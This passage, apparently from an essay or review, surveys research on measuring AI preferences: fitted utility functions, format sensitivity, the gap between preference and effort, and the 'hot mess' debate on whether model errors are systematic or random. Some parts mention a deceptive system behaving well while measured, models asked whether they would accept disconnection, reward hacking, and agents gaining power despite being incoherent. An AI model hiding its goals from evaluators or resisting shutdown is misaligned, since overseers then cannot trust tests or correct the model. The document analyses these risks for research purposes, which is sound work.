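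A model does not always give the same answer to the same prompt, so they fitted a *random-utility model*, in which an outcome's utility varies from one occasion to the next. The utility of outcome x follows a normal distribution with mean μ_x and variance σ_x². The probability of choosing x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²)),

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z. If the means are 1 and 0 and both standard deviations are 0.5, the model chooses x 92 per cent of the time. If the means are equal, it chooses each outcome half the time.

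The random-utility model could fit the choices poorly, because it has only 1,000 adjustable numbers, a mean and a variance for each of 500 outcomes, to account for choices between 124,750 pairs. Mazeika and colleagues fitted these numbers to some of the choices and used them to predict others. The predictions were more accurate for more capable language models, as measured by their scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects.

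### Tests of consistency

Mazeika and colleagues found that the largest models' preferences formed cycles, the pattern that a money pump exploits, in fewer than 1 per cent of sets of three outcomes. Answering every question at random would produce cycles in 25 per cent of sets.

They also tested whether the models valued gambles consistently. For an expected utility maximiser, the utility of a 50 per cent chance of $100 and a 50 per cent chance of nothing is halfway between the utilities of $100 and of nothing. The gap between a gamble's fitted utility and the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' utilities shrank as capability rose. It also shrank with capability when the models had to supply the probabilities themselves. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 US presidential election should be the average of the utilities of each possible candidate winning, weighted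 by the model's own probabilities. In these cases, the correlation between the size of the gap and the exam score was −0.68.

This result is more surprising than the lack of cycles. The distances on the fitted scale come from how often a model's answers vary, and the fitting procedure does not force them to match the model's attitude to risk.

Another test used 20 scenarios in which two starting situations led to a good or a bad ending with different probabilities. Larger models tended to value a starting situation according to how likely it was to lead to the good ending. This pattern disappeared when the researchers substituted implausible probabilities, such as hard work making a promotion less likely.

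Finally, the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting from a particular museum the model would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time. This is good evidence that the utility scale captures more than a habit of answering "A" or "B", but a forecaster who relied on it would still have been wrong in up to 40 per cent of cases. The test also measured only what the models said they would do.

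### Option order and the chance to decline

The fitted utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini hardly changed when Mazeika and colleagues translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, relabelled the options or placed the questions among logs of programming work. Every version forced the model to choose.

The order of the options affected the choice for some pairs. When GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" whichever was option A. It chose the money in both orders when the sum was $10,000, and the car in both orders when the sum was $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues infer that a model gives the same letter in both orders when it is indifferent between the options. They therefore average over both orders, so that "always A" counts as an even split. Averaging made the fitted utilities better at predicting other choices.

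That reading of the example is sensible, but averaging over order discards information that a forecaster needs. An agent usually sees its options in one particular order. Where GPT-4o would reliably take the first option, the averaged scale predicts an equal chance of either. As with Simon's satisficer, an observer who knows the order can predict the choice better. The bias also differs between models, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B" in such cases.

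Giving a model a neutral option had a larger effect. Mazeika and colleagues had reported that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, asked GPT-4o to compare lives from the same set of countries on two rating scales. On a four-point scale with no neutral answer, it favoured some countries over others. On a five-point scale, it chose "No preference" for every pair.

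The two findings may be compatible because of how the exchange rates were calculated. Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve U = a ln N + b to the utility of saving N lives from each country. If two countries have the same slope a, their exchange rate is

exp((b₁ − b₂)/a).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that b is 0.23 higher for Japan than for the United States and that both standard deviations are 0.5. The model then picks Japan 63 per cent of the time when the numbers of lives are equal, which is a weak preference. The exchange rate is 1.26 American lives for each Japanese life if a is 1, but rises to 10 if a is 0.1. A high rate can therefore come from a weak preference between countries when the number of lives has little effect on the model's choices. With a preference this weak, the model could easily choose a neutral option instead if it were offered one.

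Another possibility is that GPT-4o has learned to answer that all lives are equal whenever the options allow it. Researchers could test this by asking it to choose between saving nine Americans and saving one Japanese person, while also allowing a neutral answer. A model that gave no weight to nationality would save the nine, and a model that really valued one Japanese life as much as ten American lives would save the one. A model that had only learned to decline such comparisons would choose the neutral answer.

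Khan and colleagues found that other changes of format also affected models' responses. They gave five models 180 questions from international opinion surveys. Reversing the order of the possible answers, or asking for a number instead of the answer's text, often shifted the models' responses by more than the standard deviation between countries in people's responses. When the models compared job applicants' cover letters, some of their preferences changed substantially if they were asked for reasons before the rating. A utility scale fitted in one format is therefore weak evidence about choices in another.

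Benchmarks of economic rationality can show whether a model is able to solve decision problems, rather than whether its preferences are stable. *STEER* (Raman, Amouyal and colleagues, 2024) divided rational decision-making into many small elements, scored 14 language models on them and combined the scores into a report card. A model could answer every question about expected utility correctly and still be inconsistent about which outcomes it prefers.

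### Making models carry out their choices

Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people report, from revealed preferences, which they show by choosing. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) applies the distinction to language models by comparing the principles they endorse with their decisions in concrete scenarios. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues object in *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) that these decisions are still hypothetical, because a model can say it would divert a runaway trolley without having to divert one.

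One experiment required 20 models from ten providers to perform the tasks they chose. The models picked between questions to answer, between pieces of professional work, and between shorter and longer versions of the same job. When choosing between questions, more capable models had stronger preferences and fewer cycles, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. The correlation between capability and the logarithm of the cycle rate was −0.67. These results extend the main findings of Mazeika and colleagues to newer models and to choices with a small real consequence.

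Option order complicates this evidence too. When Wang and colleagues excluded models that strongly favoured one position, the correlation for questions weakened to −0.60. For professional work, with 13 models left, it was only −0.25, too weak to establish a trend. They regard the results for all 20 models as more representative, because a cycle is incoherent whatever causes it. That is reasonable for measuring coherence, but an observer who knows the order of the options and the model's bias can predict the cycles that the bias causes.

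Some of the preferences would help a forecaster. The models tended to avoid questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome. The fitted effect implies that a model choosing between such a question and an otherwise similar one with the baseline rating would pick the first only about 14 per cent of the time. More capable models were also more likely to choose the short version of a job when it was tedious than when it was creative.

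However, the preferences that models show in writing may not carry over to work with tools. When the models could write about anything, 84 per cent of their essays were contemplative, but they behaved much less alike when given free time with a command line and web access. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often made mathematical pictures, while GPT-5.4 read astronomy news.

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) supports the case for stable preferences with six further tests, including ones for whether choices are transitive and whether adding an irrelevant option changes them. Models responded to the economic content of a menu, not to its irrelevant features. The paper adds that a model's preferences can be stable without suiting the task delegated to it.

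### Preferences that do not affect effort

A person who cares about an outcome will usually work harder to bring it about. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether this is true of seven language models, including GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5. They first fitted utilities using the method of Mazeika and colleagues. These utilities predicted 94.4 per cent of held-out choices on average, and at least 88.9 per cent for every model and type of outcome.

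The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical incidents and translations for a supposed competition. The prompt promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. For each task, one version offered an outcome from the top third of that model's own ranking, and another offered one from the bottom third. Other language models judged which entry was better without seeing the promised outcome. Zhou and Ackerman also tried other changes to the prompt:

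| Change to the prompt | Compared with | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome the model ranks high | outcome it ranks low | 51.2% |
| Plea to do well | no plea | 76.8% |
| "You are a world-class [writer]" | "You are a skilled [writer]" | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome | no outcome | 40.5% |

The 95 per cent confidence interval for the first row runs from 48.7 to 53.6, so the result is consistent with no effect. The result for the plea shows that the models could have done better work and that the judges would have noticed.

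Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent choices are not evidence that the preferred outcomes motivate a model. There is another possible explanation, which concerns beliefs. For an expected utility maximiser, the benefit of extra effort is

(increase in the chance of winning) × (utility of winning − utility of losing).

If a model thinks that the sponsor is fictional, or that a better essay is no more likely to win, extra effort has no benefit, however much the model likes the outcome. The last row of the table shows that the models did not ignore the sponsor. But they may have learned a general reluctance to help with harmful projects, which would not require them to believe in the competition. Researchers could separate the two explanations by asking the models to bet on whether the sponsor will pay and whether effort will help. Either way, the utilities predicted 94 per cent of choices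 but not the quality of the work.

Preferences may affect other behaviour more strongly. As Zhou and Ackerman summarise it, a 2026 study by Slama and colleagues found that models' preferences predicted their advice about donations and their refusals, but had mixed or no effects on task performance. *Value Leakage* (2026) reports that when an agentic task leads to a donation, how long models persist depends on who will receive the money. A forecaster should therefore test whether a preference predicts the behaviour of interest, such as persistence, refusal or quality of work.

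### A good fit and a wrong forecast

Even an agent that always acts on its preferences can surprise an observer who has measured them correctly. Suppose a language model orders spare parts for a workshop. From its pairwise choices, an observer fits these utilities:

- the right part arrives on Monday: 2
- the right part arrives on Wednesday: 1
- the wrong part arrives: −2

If the two variances in each comparison add up to 1, the scale predicts that the agent prefers Monday to Wednesday 84 per cent of the time, and either of them to the wrong part more than 99 per cent of the time. Suppose the agent's answers match these figures exactly.

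The agent now has to choose a supplier. The usual one always delivers the right part on Wednesday. The fast one delivers on Monday, but has recently changed its catalogue, so half of all orders now bring the wrong part. The agent learned the old catalogue and puts this risk at 2 per cent. If its choices between suppliers vary as much as its choices between outcomes, the forecasts are:

| Risk used in the forecast | Expected utility, fast supplier | Expected utility, usual supplier | Chance of choosing the fast supplier |
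|---|---|---|---|
| True risk, 50% | 0 | 1 | 16% |
| Agent's estimate, 2% | 1.92 | 1 | 82% |

An observer who combines the fitted utilities with the true risk expects the agent to use the usual supplier. In this *off-model situation*, the agent will probably use the fast supplier instead, and half the time it will get the outcome it ranks last.

Measuring the utilities more accurately would not correct the forecast. Testing whether the agent values gambles consistently would not correct it either, because the agent would pass the test by rating "order from the fast supplier" at 1.92, exactly the average that its own estimate implies.

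A fitted utility function thus predicts which of two described outcomes a model will say it prefers when asked in a format like the one used to fit the function. To predict an action, an observer also needs the inputs to Simon's second recipe: what the model believes each available action will cause, which actions it considers, and how far ahead it plans.

### Measuring beliefs and planning as well

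In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) measured models' beliefs separately from their decisions by asking for the probability that a patient had an illness in one prompt and for a diagnosis in another. They then estimated how bad each kind of error must be for the diagnoses to make sense given those probabilities.

The beliefs are necessary because the same decision can reflect very different preferences. If deferring the decision is not an option, a model that puts the probability of illness at p should diagnose it when

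p × (cost of missing an illness) > (1 − p) × (cost of a false alarm).

A model that diagnoses an illness it considers 20 per cent likely must be treating a missed illness as more than four times as bad as a false alarm, whereas at 50 per cent it need only treat it as slightly worse.

Yamin and colleagues tested DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Scout and GPT-5 (at two levels of reasoning) on four medical problems. The models' decisions were fairly, though not perfectly, consistent with their beliefs and with the costs inferred from those decisions. All the models struggled to describe these costs and to adopt different ones when a prompt specified them. The inferred costs predicted the models' actions much better than their stated preferences did.

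*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) also models imperfect planning. It studied Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B in three games of up to five rounds, in which a model had to weigh its own earnings against a partner's earnings, equality and the environment. In one game, the two players could lose their money if their combined contributions were too small.

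A small contribution in such a game might mean that the model does not care about its partner, or that it fails to think about later rounds. Abels and colleagues therefore estimated preferences and planning together. Their formula for the probability of choosing action a is

P(a) = (1 − ε) × [(1 − ω) × p_full(a) + ω × p_one(a)] + ε/n.

Here p_full applies when the model considers all the remaining rounds, and p_one when it considers only the present one. Both give better actions a higher probability and allow for a tendency to repeat the previous action. The model plans only one step ahead with probability ω, and picks at random among the n available actions with probability ε. Other fitted parameters set how strongly the model favours better actions and how much it discounts later rounds.

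This combined account predicted new choices better than one that fitted preferences but assumed optimal planning and almost no randomness, which is direct evidence for describing these models as bounded optimisers. However, it separates preferences from planning limits imperfectly, because different mixtures of the two can sometimes explain the same choices.

The researchers also gave the models 15 tests of preference outside the games, ten of them established and five newly designed. In these tests, without any instructions about what to value, all three models weighted a partner's payoff about as heavily as their own. In the games, they gave the partner's payoff almost no weight. The difference remained in the final round, when there was no future to plan for, so short-sightedness cannot explain all of it.

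Behaviour in one game was a better guide to behaviour in another. When the models played characters with specified values, predictions based on their behaviour in another game were usually at least as accurate as forecasts based on the specified values and an assumption of optimal play. But the transfer had limits. Models playing a character told to care only about the environment gave it an average weight of 0.99 in the game about avoiding a shared loss, but 0.42 in a game about harvesting a shared resource.

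In all these games, the prompt told the model exactly how its partner would behave. Abels and colleagues warn that with an unknown partner, a model's mistaken expectations could look like preferences. An observer would make this error if they watched the workshop agent order from the fast supplier and assumed that it knew the true risk of 50 per cent. For the choice to make sense at that risk, the wrong part would need a utility above 0, but its actual utility to the agent is −2. The observer would conclude that the agent hardly minds getting the wrong part, and would expect it to keep using the fast supplier after learning about the new catalogue, when in fact it would probably stop.

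## Experiments and a survey on whether errors are systematic or random

In 2023 the machine learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein proposed that the more intelligent an agent is, the less coherent its behaviour tends to be. This *hot mess* hypothesis contradicts the view that capable systems come to resemble ideal utility maximisers, and it would change how to forecast failures. An agent that competently pursues a wrong goal, or acts on false beliefs about the world, makes the same mistake whenever it faces the same situation, so an observer who has seen the mistake once can expect it again. The observer can't do this with an incoherent agent, because its mistakes differ each time.

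### A survey of intelligence and coherence

*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) describes how Sohl-Dickstein first tested the hypothesis by surveying 14 acquaintances, all with research experience in neuroscience or machine learning. Four people together listed 60 entities: AI models, non-human organisms, well-known people, and institutions such as companies and governments. Five people then ranked all 60 by intelligence, and six ranked them by coherence. Nobody did both rankings, and Sohl-Dickstein did not tell the raters the hypothesis.

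The more intelligent one group of raters judged an entity to be, the less coherent the other group tended to judge it. This was true among living creatures, among AI models and among organisations. However, raters largely agreed about intelligence but differed widely about coherence.

One reason may be that the coherence question combined three questions. It asked how well a single fixed utility function explains the entity's behaviour, how well the behaviour fits a self-consistent set of goals, and how far the entity avoids undermining itself. A commenter on *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* (RobertM, 2026), a critique on the forum LessWrong, objects that the question conflates having simple goals with lacking internal conflict. A thermostat has a simpler goal than Google, so it scores higher on the first two questions. But an agent can have many complicated goals and pursue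 all of them skilfully. The commenter's example of internal conflict is a person who keeps making and abandoning the same kind of commitment, despite the approach's record of failure.

The choice of entities may also have produced part of the pattern. An organisation can become well known by being clever or by being single-minded, and one that is neither probably wouldn't be included in the survey. Among the organisations included, the less clever ones will tend to be more single-minded, even if the two qualities are unrelated in organisations generally. The survey is a reason to test the hypothesis, as Sohl-Dickstein presented it, but only weak evidence for it.

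### Bias, variance and error-incoherence

Hägele and colleagues, who include Sohl-Dickstein, replaced opinions with measurements. They gave a model the same task many times and divided its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the error in the model's average behaviour, and variance measures how much its attempts differ from that average. *Error-incoherence* is variance divided by total error. It is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time, and close to 1 if its attempts scatter around the right answer.

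The arithmetic is simplest for a coding agent whose program must pass a unit test, a small automatic check that the program works. Score each run 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and let p be the share of runs that pass. Then

bias² = (1 − p)², variance = p(1 − p), error = 1 − p,

and error-incoherence equals p. On a single test, in other words, it is just the pass rate. An agent that passes 90 per cent of the time scores 0.9 and one that passes 10 per cent of the time scores 0.1, although both have a variance of 0.09. For a set of tests, Hägele and colleagues add up the variances and the errors before dividing. A test that the agent always fails therefore lowers the ratio, and a test that it always passes has no effect.

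The main measure for multiple-choice questions was based on KL divergence, the quantity that also determines which belief a misspecified learner ends up with. Suppose a question has two options, and a model gives the correct one, A, a probability of 90 per cent on one attempt and 40 per cent on the next. The error of an attempt is −ln of the probability given to A, so the average error is (0.11 + 0.92)/2 = 0.51. The average behaviour is the geometric mean of the two sets of probabilities, rescaled to add up to 1, which gives A 71 per cent. The bias term is −ln 0.71 = 0.34. The remaining 0.17 is variance, so error-incoherence is 0.17/0.51 = 0.33.

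The measure cannot distinguish a wrong belief from a wrong goal. The delivery robot with the wrong map has an error-incoherence of 0, and it would also score 0 if its goal were to arrive late.

### The effect of longer reasoning

Hägele and colleagues did their research in the summer of 2025 with Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family of open models. They used four kinds of task:

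- GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and MMLU, both multiple-choice;
- SWE-bench, in which an agent repairs real software and unit tests check the result;
- questions about safety, such as whether the model would accept being disconnected;
- an artificial optimisation problem.

The models attempted every question at least 30 times, usually with a new random seed each time. For GPQA and MMLU, the worked examples in the prompt also varied. On one question about disconnection, chosen because its variance was among the highest, Sonnet 4 switched between the two answers on almost every attempt.

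Their most robust finding is that error-incoherence rises as models reason longer or take more actions. When they sorted questions by how long a model reasoned about them on average, its errors were more scattered on the questions it reasoned about longer. This held for all the models and kinds of task they tested.

Sohaib Imran objected on LessWrong that this is trivial, because models make more mistakes on harder tasks and there is no reason to expect more misaligned behaviour too. But mistakes count as variance only if they differ between attempts. A model that has a common misconception about physics will give the same wrong answer every time, which counts as bias. In the coding task, error-incoherence on each test equals the pass rate, so it would have fallen if longer repairs simply made the agent fail every test more often. It rose instead, which means that a larger share of the failures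 on long repairs came from tests that the agent sometimes passes.

Hägele and colleagues also split the attempts at each question at their median length. Error-incoherence was much higher in the longer half, although accuracy was about the same in both. Differences in difficulty between questions cannot explain this result, but it does not establish that longer reasoning causes scattered answers. According to *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper*, the cause may lie in the questions, because a long chain of reasoning can plausibly justify more of the available answers than a short one. A model might also reason for longer because it is already undecided. Whichever explanation is right, an observer can use the correlation to predict that an agent taking unusually long over a task may well end differently on its next attempt.

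### Larger models, larger budgets and voting

The results for model size were mixed. Within the Qwen3 family, which goes up to 32 billion parameters, larger models made fewer errors on all groups of MMLU questions. Their errors were more consistent than those of smaller models on the easiest group and less consistent on the hardest, though the trend on the hardest group was noisy. Google's Gemma 3 models showed the same pattern on MMLU, but error-incoherence in Meta's Llama 3 models did not rise with size even on the hardest questions. Overall, reasoning length predicted error-incoherence better than size did.

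A simple account of learning would explain both trends: a model's errors become less consistent while it is learning a kind of task and more consistent once it has nearly mastered it. Suppose a small model never answers any of ten hard questions correctly, and a larger one gets each right half the time. With the pass-or-fail scoring above, error-incoherence rises from 0 to 0.5. On ten easy questions, suppose the small model gets each of nine right 90 per cent of the time and always fails the tenth, so its error-incoherence is 0.81/1.9 = 0.43. If a larger model always gets the nine right but still always fails the tenth, error-incoherence falls to 0.

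Raising a model's reasoning budget, which lets it reason for longer, slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model tested except Sonnet 4. The reduction was much smaller than the difference in error-incoherence between naturally short and long attempts. Hägele and colleagues suggest that a larger budget gives the model more opportunity to go back and correct itself.

Combining attempts helped more. The researchers took 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged the probabilities in groups of up to 32. As statistical theory predicts, variance was inversely proportional to group size, and bias stayed the same. For example, if bias² and variance are both 0.10, averaging ten attempts reduces variance to 0.01 and error-incoherence from 0.5 to 0.09. But an agent that acts in the world often cannot undo an action and try again. Averaging also does not correct a shared wrong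 belief, since ten robots with the same faulty map would all choose the closed route.

### Transformers that imitate an optimiser

The artificial problem was meant to test whether a model learns the right objective before it learns to pursue that objective reliably. The objective was to find the lowest point of a four-dimensional bowl,

f(x) = ½(x − b)ᵀA(x − b),

where b is the lowest point and the matrix A makes the bowl about 50 times as steep in one direction as in another. A conventional optimiser descended the bowl from 20,000 random starting points, taking 4,096 small steps each time. Hägele and colleagues trained transformers with between 47,000 and 5 million parameters to predict its next step, written as a string of digits. They then let each transformer take 2,048 steps of its own from 4,096 starting points.

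Here bias is the distance from the lowest point to the average of the finishing points, and variance is the spread of the finishing points. A one-dimensional case with invented numbers shows the pattern they found. The lowest point is at 0, and each model starts from two places:

| Model | Finishing points | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 2 and 6 | 16 | 4 | 20 | 0.20 |
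| Large | −1 and 2 | 0.25 | 2.25 | 2.5 | 0.90 |

The larger transformers had lower bias and variance, but bias fell much faster with size. Hägele and colleagues conclude that models learn the correct objective before they learn to carry out long sequences of actions towards it.

RobertM replies that the small transformers lacked the ability to follow the path and stopped making progress after a certain point, rather than pursuing a different objective. Their steady bias came from this incompetence, though a goal could produce the same bias. David Johnston, who defended the paper in the comments, still sees the faster fall in bias as some evidence that models learn the right target first.

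The variance in this test also differs from the variance in the others. The transformers always chose the most probable next digit, so a given starting point led to the same finish every time, and an observer who had seen one run from that point could predict all later ones exactly. The finishing points varied only because the starting points did. If the starting points surround the lowest point evenly, a model that never moved would have no bias, so low bias alone does not show that a model has learned the objective. The experiment shows that a model trained only to imitate an optimiser can drift off course over a long run, but it is weaker evidence about random behaviour.

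### A better model with a worse score

Because error-incoherence is a ratio, it can rise while a model improves in every respect:

| | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Model 2 | 0.02 | 0.004 | 0.016 | 0.80 |

Model 2's error is a tenth of model 1's, and its attempts also vary less. Its score is higher only because its bias has fallen even more than its variation.

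The score can also change without any change in an agent's preferences or in how randomly it chooses. The workshop agent that underestimated the risk of receiving the wrong part chose the fast supplier 82 per cent of the time. If we count the usual supplier as the right choice, the agent was right 18 per cent of the time and its error-incoherence was 0.18. Once it learned the true risk, it chose the usual supplier 84 per cent of the time, and its error-incoherence rose to 0.84. Correcting the false belief removed most of the systematic error but left the noise, so the higher score does not mean that the agent became less coherent.

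A further problem arises when a model gives only a single answer on each attempt instead of probabilities. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) points out that the geometric mean then puts nearly all its weight on the most common answer. If m is the share of attempts that give the most common answer and g is the share that give the correct one, error-incoherence is approximately

(1 − m)/(1 − g).

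For a question with two answers, this compares with a measure based on squared errors as follows:

| Correct answers | KL-based score | Squared-error score |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| 60% | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| 40% | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| 10% | 0.11 | 0.10 |

The KL-based measure gives the same incoherence score on a question to a model that is wrong once in a hundred attempts and one that is wrong 40 times. Hägele and colleagues asked the commercial models for probabilities in their main GPQA tests, so the problem applies mainly to their other multiple-choice tests. They also found similar trends with squared errors. The flaw is a good reason to distrust the exact scores, but probably not the finding about length.

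### The critique and the revisions

RobertM mainly complained that Hägele and colleagues had defined "incoherence" narrowly but drew conclusions about incoherence in the ordinary sense. By their definition, a broken model that always gives the same answer is perfectly coherent, while a superintelligent system could be highly "incoherent" merely because it hardly ever made a systematic error. RobertM also accused them of emphasising the few results in which larger models did worse. For Gemma 3, error-incoherence fell with size on four of five groups of questions. After Johnston pointed out that many other comparisons had no clear direction, RobertM instead claimed that coherence stayed the same or improved with size in most experiments.

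Another dispute is over Hägele and colleagues' argument from dynamical systems. They reason that a language model moves through a vast space of possible states, and that almost no systems of this kind act as optimisers of a fixed objective. RobertM replies that almost none write grammatical English either, yet language models do because developers train them to. Sohl-Dickstein agrees and says this is the point, since every useful property takes deliberate work. He thinks developers work hard to reduce the total error but put no meaningful effort into how it divides between bias and variance. This fairly describes the aim of training, but developers who want agents to complete long tasks have to reduce both bias and variance, so we can't tell from the argument which will fall faster.

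A member of the team conceded that the word had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. This measure does not capture how many errors a model makes or whether its errors within a single attempt are consistent with one another. Sohl-Dickstein apologised for sloppy passages in the accompanying blog post but defended the paper, maintaining that larger models do not reliably make more consistent errors and that the link with task length is "extremely robust".

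Hägele and colleagues revised the paper and the blog post after these concessions. The conference abstract had referred to "an AI's incoherence", which the revised paper calls "error-incoherence". In the blog post, they replaced the claim that "scale doesn't imply supercoherence" with the claim that scale does not imply more coherent errors. They now call the results "a piece of evidence" about future failures and include a paragraph on limitations. In the revised paper, they still predict that advanced systems will be less likely to pursue a misaligned goal consistently. The tasks cannot support much of that prediction because, by the researchers' own account, the training objectives were not meaningfully misspecified.

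### Whether inconsistent failure is less dangerous

Hägele and colleagues compare the failures they expect to industrial accidents. In their example, an AI system tries to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down. Sohl-Dickstein considers such a system less dangerous than one that consistently pursues a wrong goal, because its bad behaviour would not add up across copies of the system or over time.

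Johnston considers mostly inconsistent failures "extremely weak" evidence against a common argument for AI risk, which holds that a system's capabilities will extend to new situations better than its intended goals do. Such a system would know how to achieve its wrong goal and would have little reason to act at random, so its failures should repeat. Johnston's assessment seems right, since the measured failures were mostly wrong answers and faulty code.

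The evidence is weaker still for a system that hides its goal. RobertM notes that a deceptive system could behave well while being measured. Sohl-Dickstein replies that deception would count as bias, because the system would keep causing an outcome nobody wanted. That is true once the system stops pretending, but the tests would not include its behaviour from then on.

An agent that is inconsistent between attempts could still settle on a different goal in each run and pursue it competently to the end. Johnston thinks this is unstable, because an agent that loses track of its state is liable to pick another goal the next day. But a language-model agent can reread its own plan and notes, which may keep it pursuing the goal it started with.

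Testing and voting work better against random failures than against systematic ones. Suppose an agent takes a harmful action in 1 per cent of runs, at random. Testers who run it 300 times have a 95 per cent chance of seeing the harm. If three independent copies vote on each action, the risk falls to about 0.03 per cent. Suppose instead that the agent always does harm in one kind of situation, which makes up 1 per cent of its work. Testers who leave that situation out won't find the problem, however many runs they do. When the situation arises, all three copies will vote for the harmful action.

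However, without such safeguards random failures are just as frequent, and 1,000 runs would include about ten of them. If even one is irreversible and severe enough, it matters little that the next run would have gone well.

An agent also does not need much coherence to gain power. Another commenter on RobertM's post argues that a more intelligent agent can disempower a more coherent one if the gap in intelligence is large enough. People constantly undermine their own plans, yet have far more influence over the world than any other animal. The proofs about retargetable agents likewise show a tendency to seek power in decision procedures that are far from optimal. An inconsistent system might waste much of its capability and still have enough left to do great harm.

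Hägele and colleagues expect systematic failures to outweigh random ones in one case. They divide bias into the gap between the model's behaviour and its training objective, and the gap between that objective and what the developers intended. As models become more capable, the variance and the first gap may both shrink towards zero. The second gap does not, because a model that perfectly maximises a flawed score still has the wrong goal. They therefore think developers should worry relatively more about flawed training objectives and *reward hacking*, in which a system earns a high score without doing what its developers wanted.

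One objection to extending the measure to more open-ended work is that variation between attempts may be a sign of skill. In games such as rock-paper-scissors, for example, the best strategy is to choose at random. The tests by Hägele and colleagues avoid this problem because each has a fixed target, such as a correct answer or a passed unit test. But a negotiation or a cyberattack may have many good solutions, and an observer could easily mistake deliberate variety for confusion.

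### Repeated attempts by newer models

By November 2026 the leading models made far fewer mistakes than those of 2025, and researchers had tested whether the remaining mistakes repeat. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting mugs in a picture. The questions form 136 families, each with four versions of the same problem. The researchers collected six answers per question from each model and calculated how often it would be right on one attempt, on at least one of four, and on all four.

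The best five models answered 96 to 98 per cent of the questions correctly on a single attempt. Each family consisted of four versions of a problem, and these models answered all four versions correctly four times each in an average of 86 per cent of families. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, had a single-attempt rate of 97.8 per cent. If every answer had an independent 97.8 per cent chance of being right, it would have got all 16 answers right in only 70 per cent of families. It did so in 92 per cent, because its errors were concentrated on a few questions.

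The published rates also show how likely a failure is to repeat. GPT-6.2 Astra failed 2.2 per cent of single attempts, and it failed all four attempts on 2.1 per cent of questions. Once it had failed a question, it therefore had roughly a 95 per cent chance of failing the next three attempts as well. The table gives the same calculation for three models at their highest and lowest tested reasoning effort:

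| Model and effort | Right on one attempt | Right at least once in four | Right four times in four | Chance that a failure repeats three more times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, low | 94.9% | 97.9% | 90.7% | 41% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, highest | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 95% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, low | 90.9% | 95.6% | 84.4% | 48% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, highest | 95.6% | 97.0% | 93.8% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, low | 79.3% | 86.4% | 71.4% | 66% |
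| Claude Sonnet 5.5, highest | 91.7% | 94.5% | 89.2% | 66% |

More reasoning eliminated nearly all of GPT-6.2 Astra's occasional failures but left its persistent ones, as the account of learning above predicts for a task that a model has almost mastered. But Sonnet 5.5 improved a great deal without its failures becoming more or less likely to repeat. On average across the 18 models, questions that a model never answered correctly accounted for about half of the shortfall on families, and occasional failures accounted for the other half.

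*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) also suggests that reasoning can make errors more consistent, based on repeated samples from a model with fixed weights. This need not contradict the link between long reasoning and scattered errors, because the comparisons are different. Allowing a model to reason can make its answers converge, while an unusually long attempt may be a sign that the model is struggling. Hägele and colleagues found both effects, although the benefit of larger reasoning budgets was small.

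Errors that repeat are hard to detect by asking the model again. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls an error self-consistent if 15 further samples all give the same wrong answer. One standard detection method looks for answers whose meaning changes between samples. It scored 0.88 on inconsistent errors and 0.46 on self-consistent ones, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. Self-consistent errors were at least as common in larger models as in smaller ones. An observer who trusts an answer because the model keeps giving it will therefore miss the errors that a wrong world model would cause.

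An agent can also be consistent in one respect and not in another. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) separates consistency of outcomes from consistency of actions and of the time and money used. Error-incoherence concerns only outcomes. Two agents that complete every task have no error to divide into systematic and random parts, even if one follows the same steps each time and the other takes different steps each time. A forecaster who needs to predict an agent's actions, such as which files it will change, has to measure those separately.

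Kelly and colleagues chose questions that had made at least one earlier model fail, so the failure rates do not apply to ordinary use. None of the questions involves a long task, and they hardly test a model's goals. About 73 per cent of the wrong answers came from misperceiving a picture, which amounts to a false belief about the situation rather than a wrong goal.

Even these persistent failures could look random to an observer who did not repeat the question exactly, because failing one version of a problem only weakly predicted failing the other three. In one family of spatial reasoning problems, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version. That version produced 78 wrong answers in 108 attempts, while the other three together produced 11. Someone who picked a version at random each time would see occasional, scattered mistakes, but after finding the difficult version could predict that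 most of the models would fail it.

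## Incidents with deployed systems

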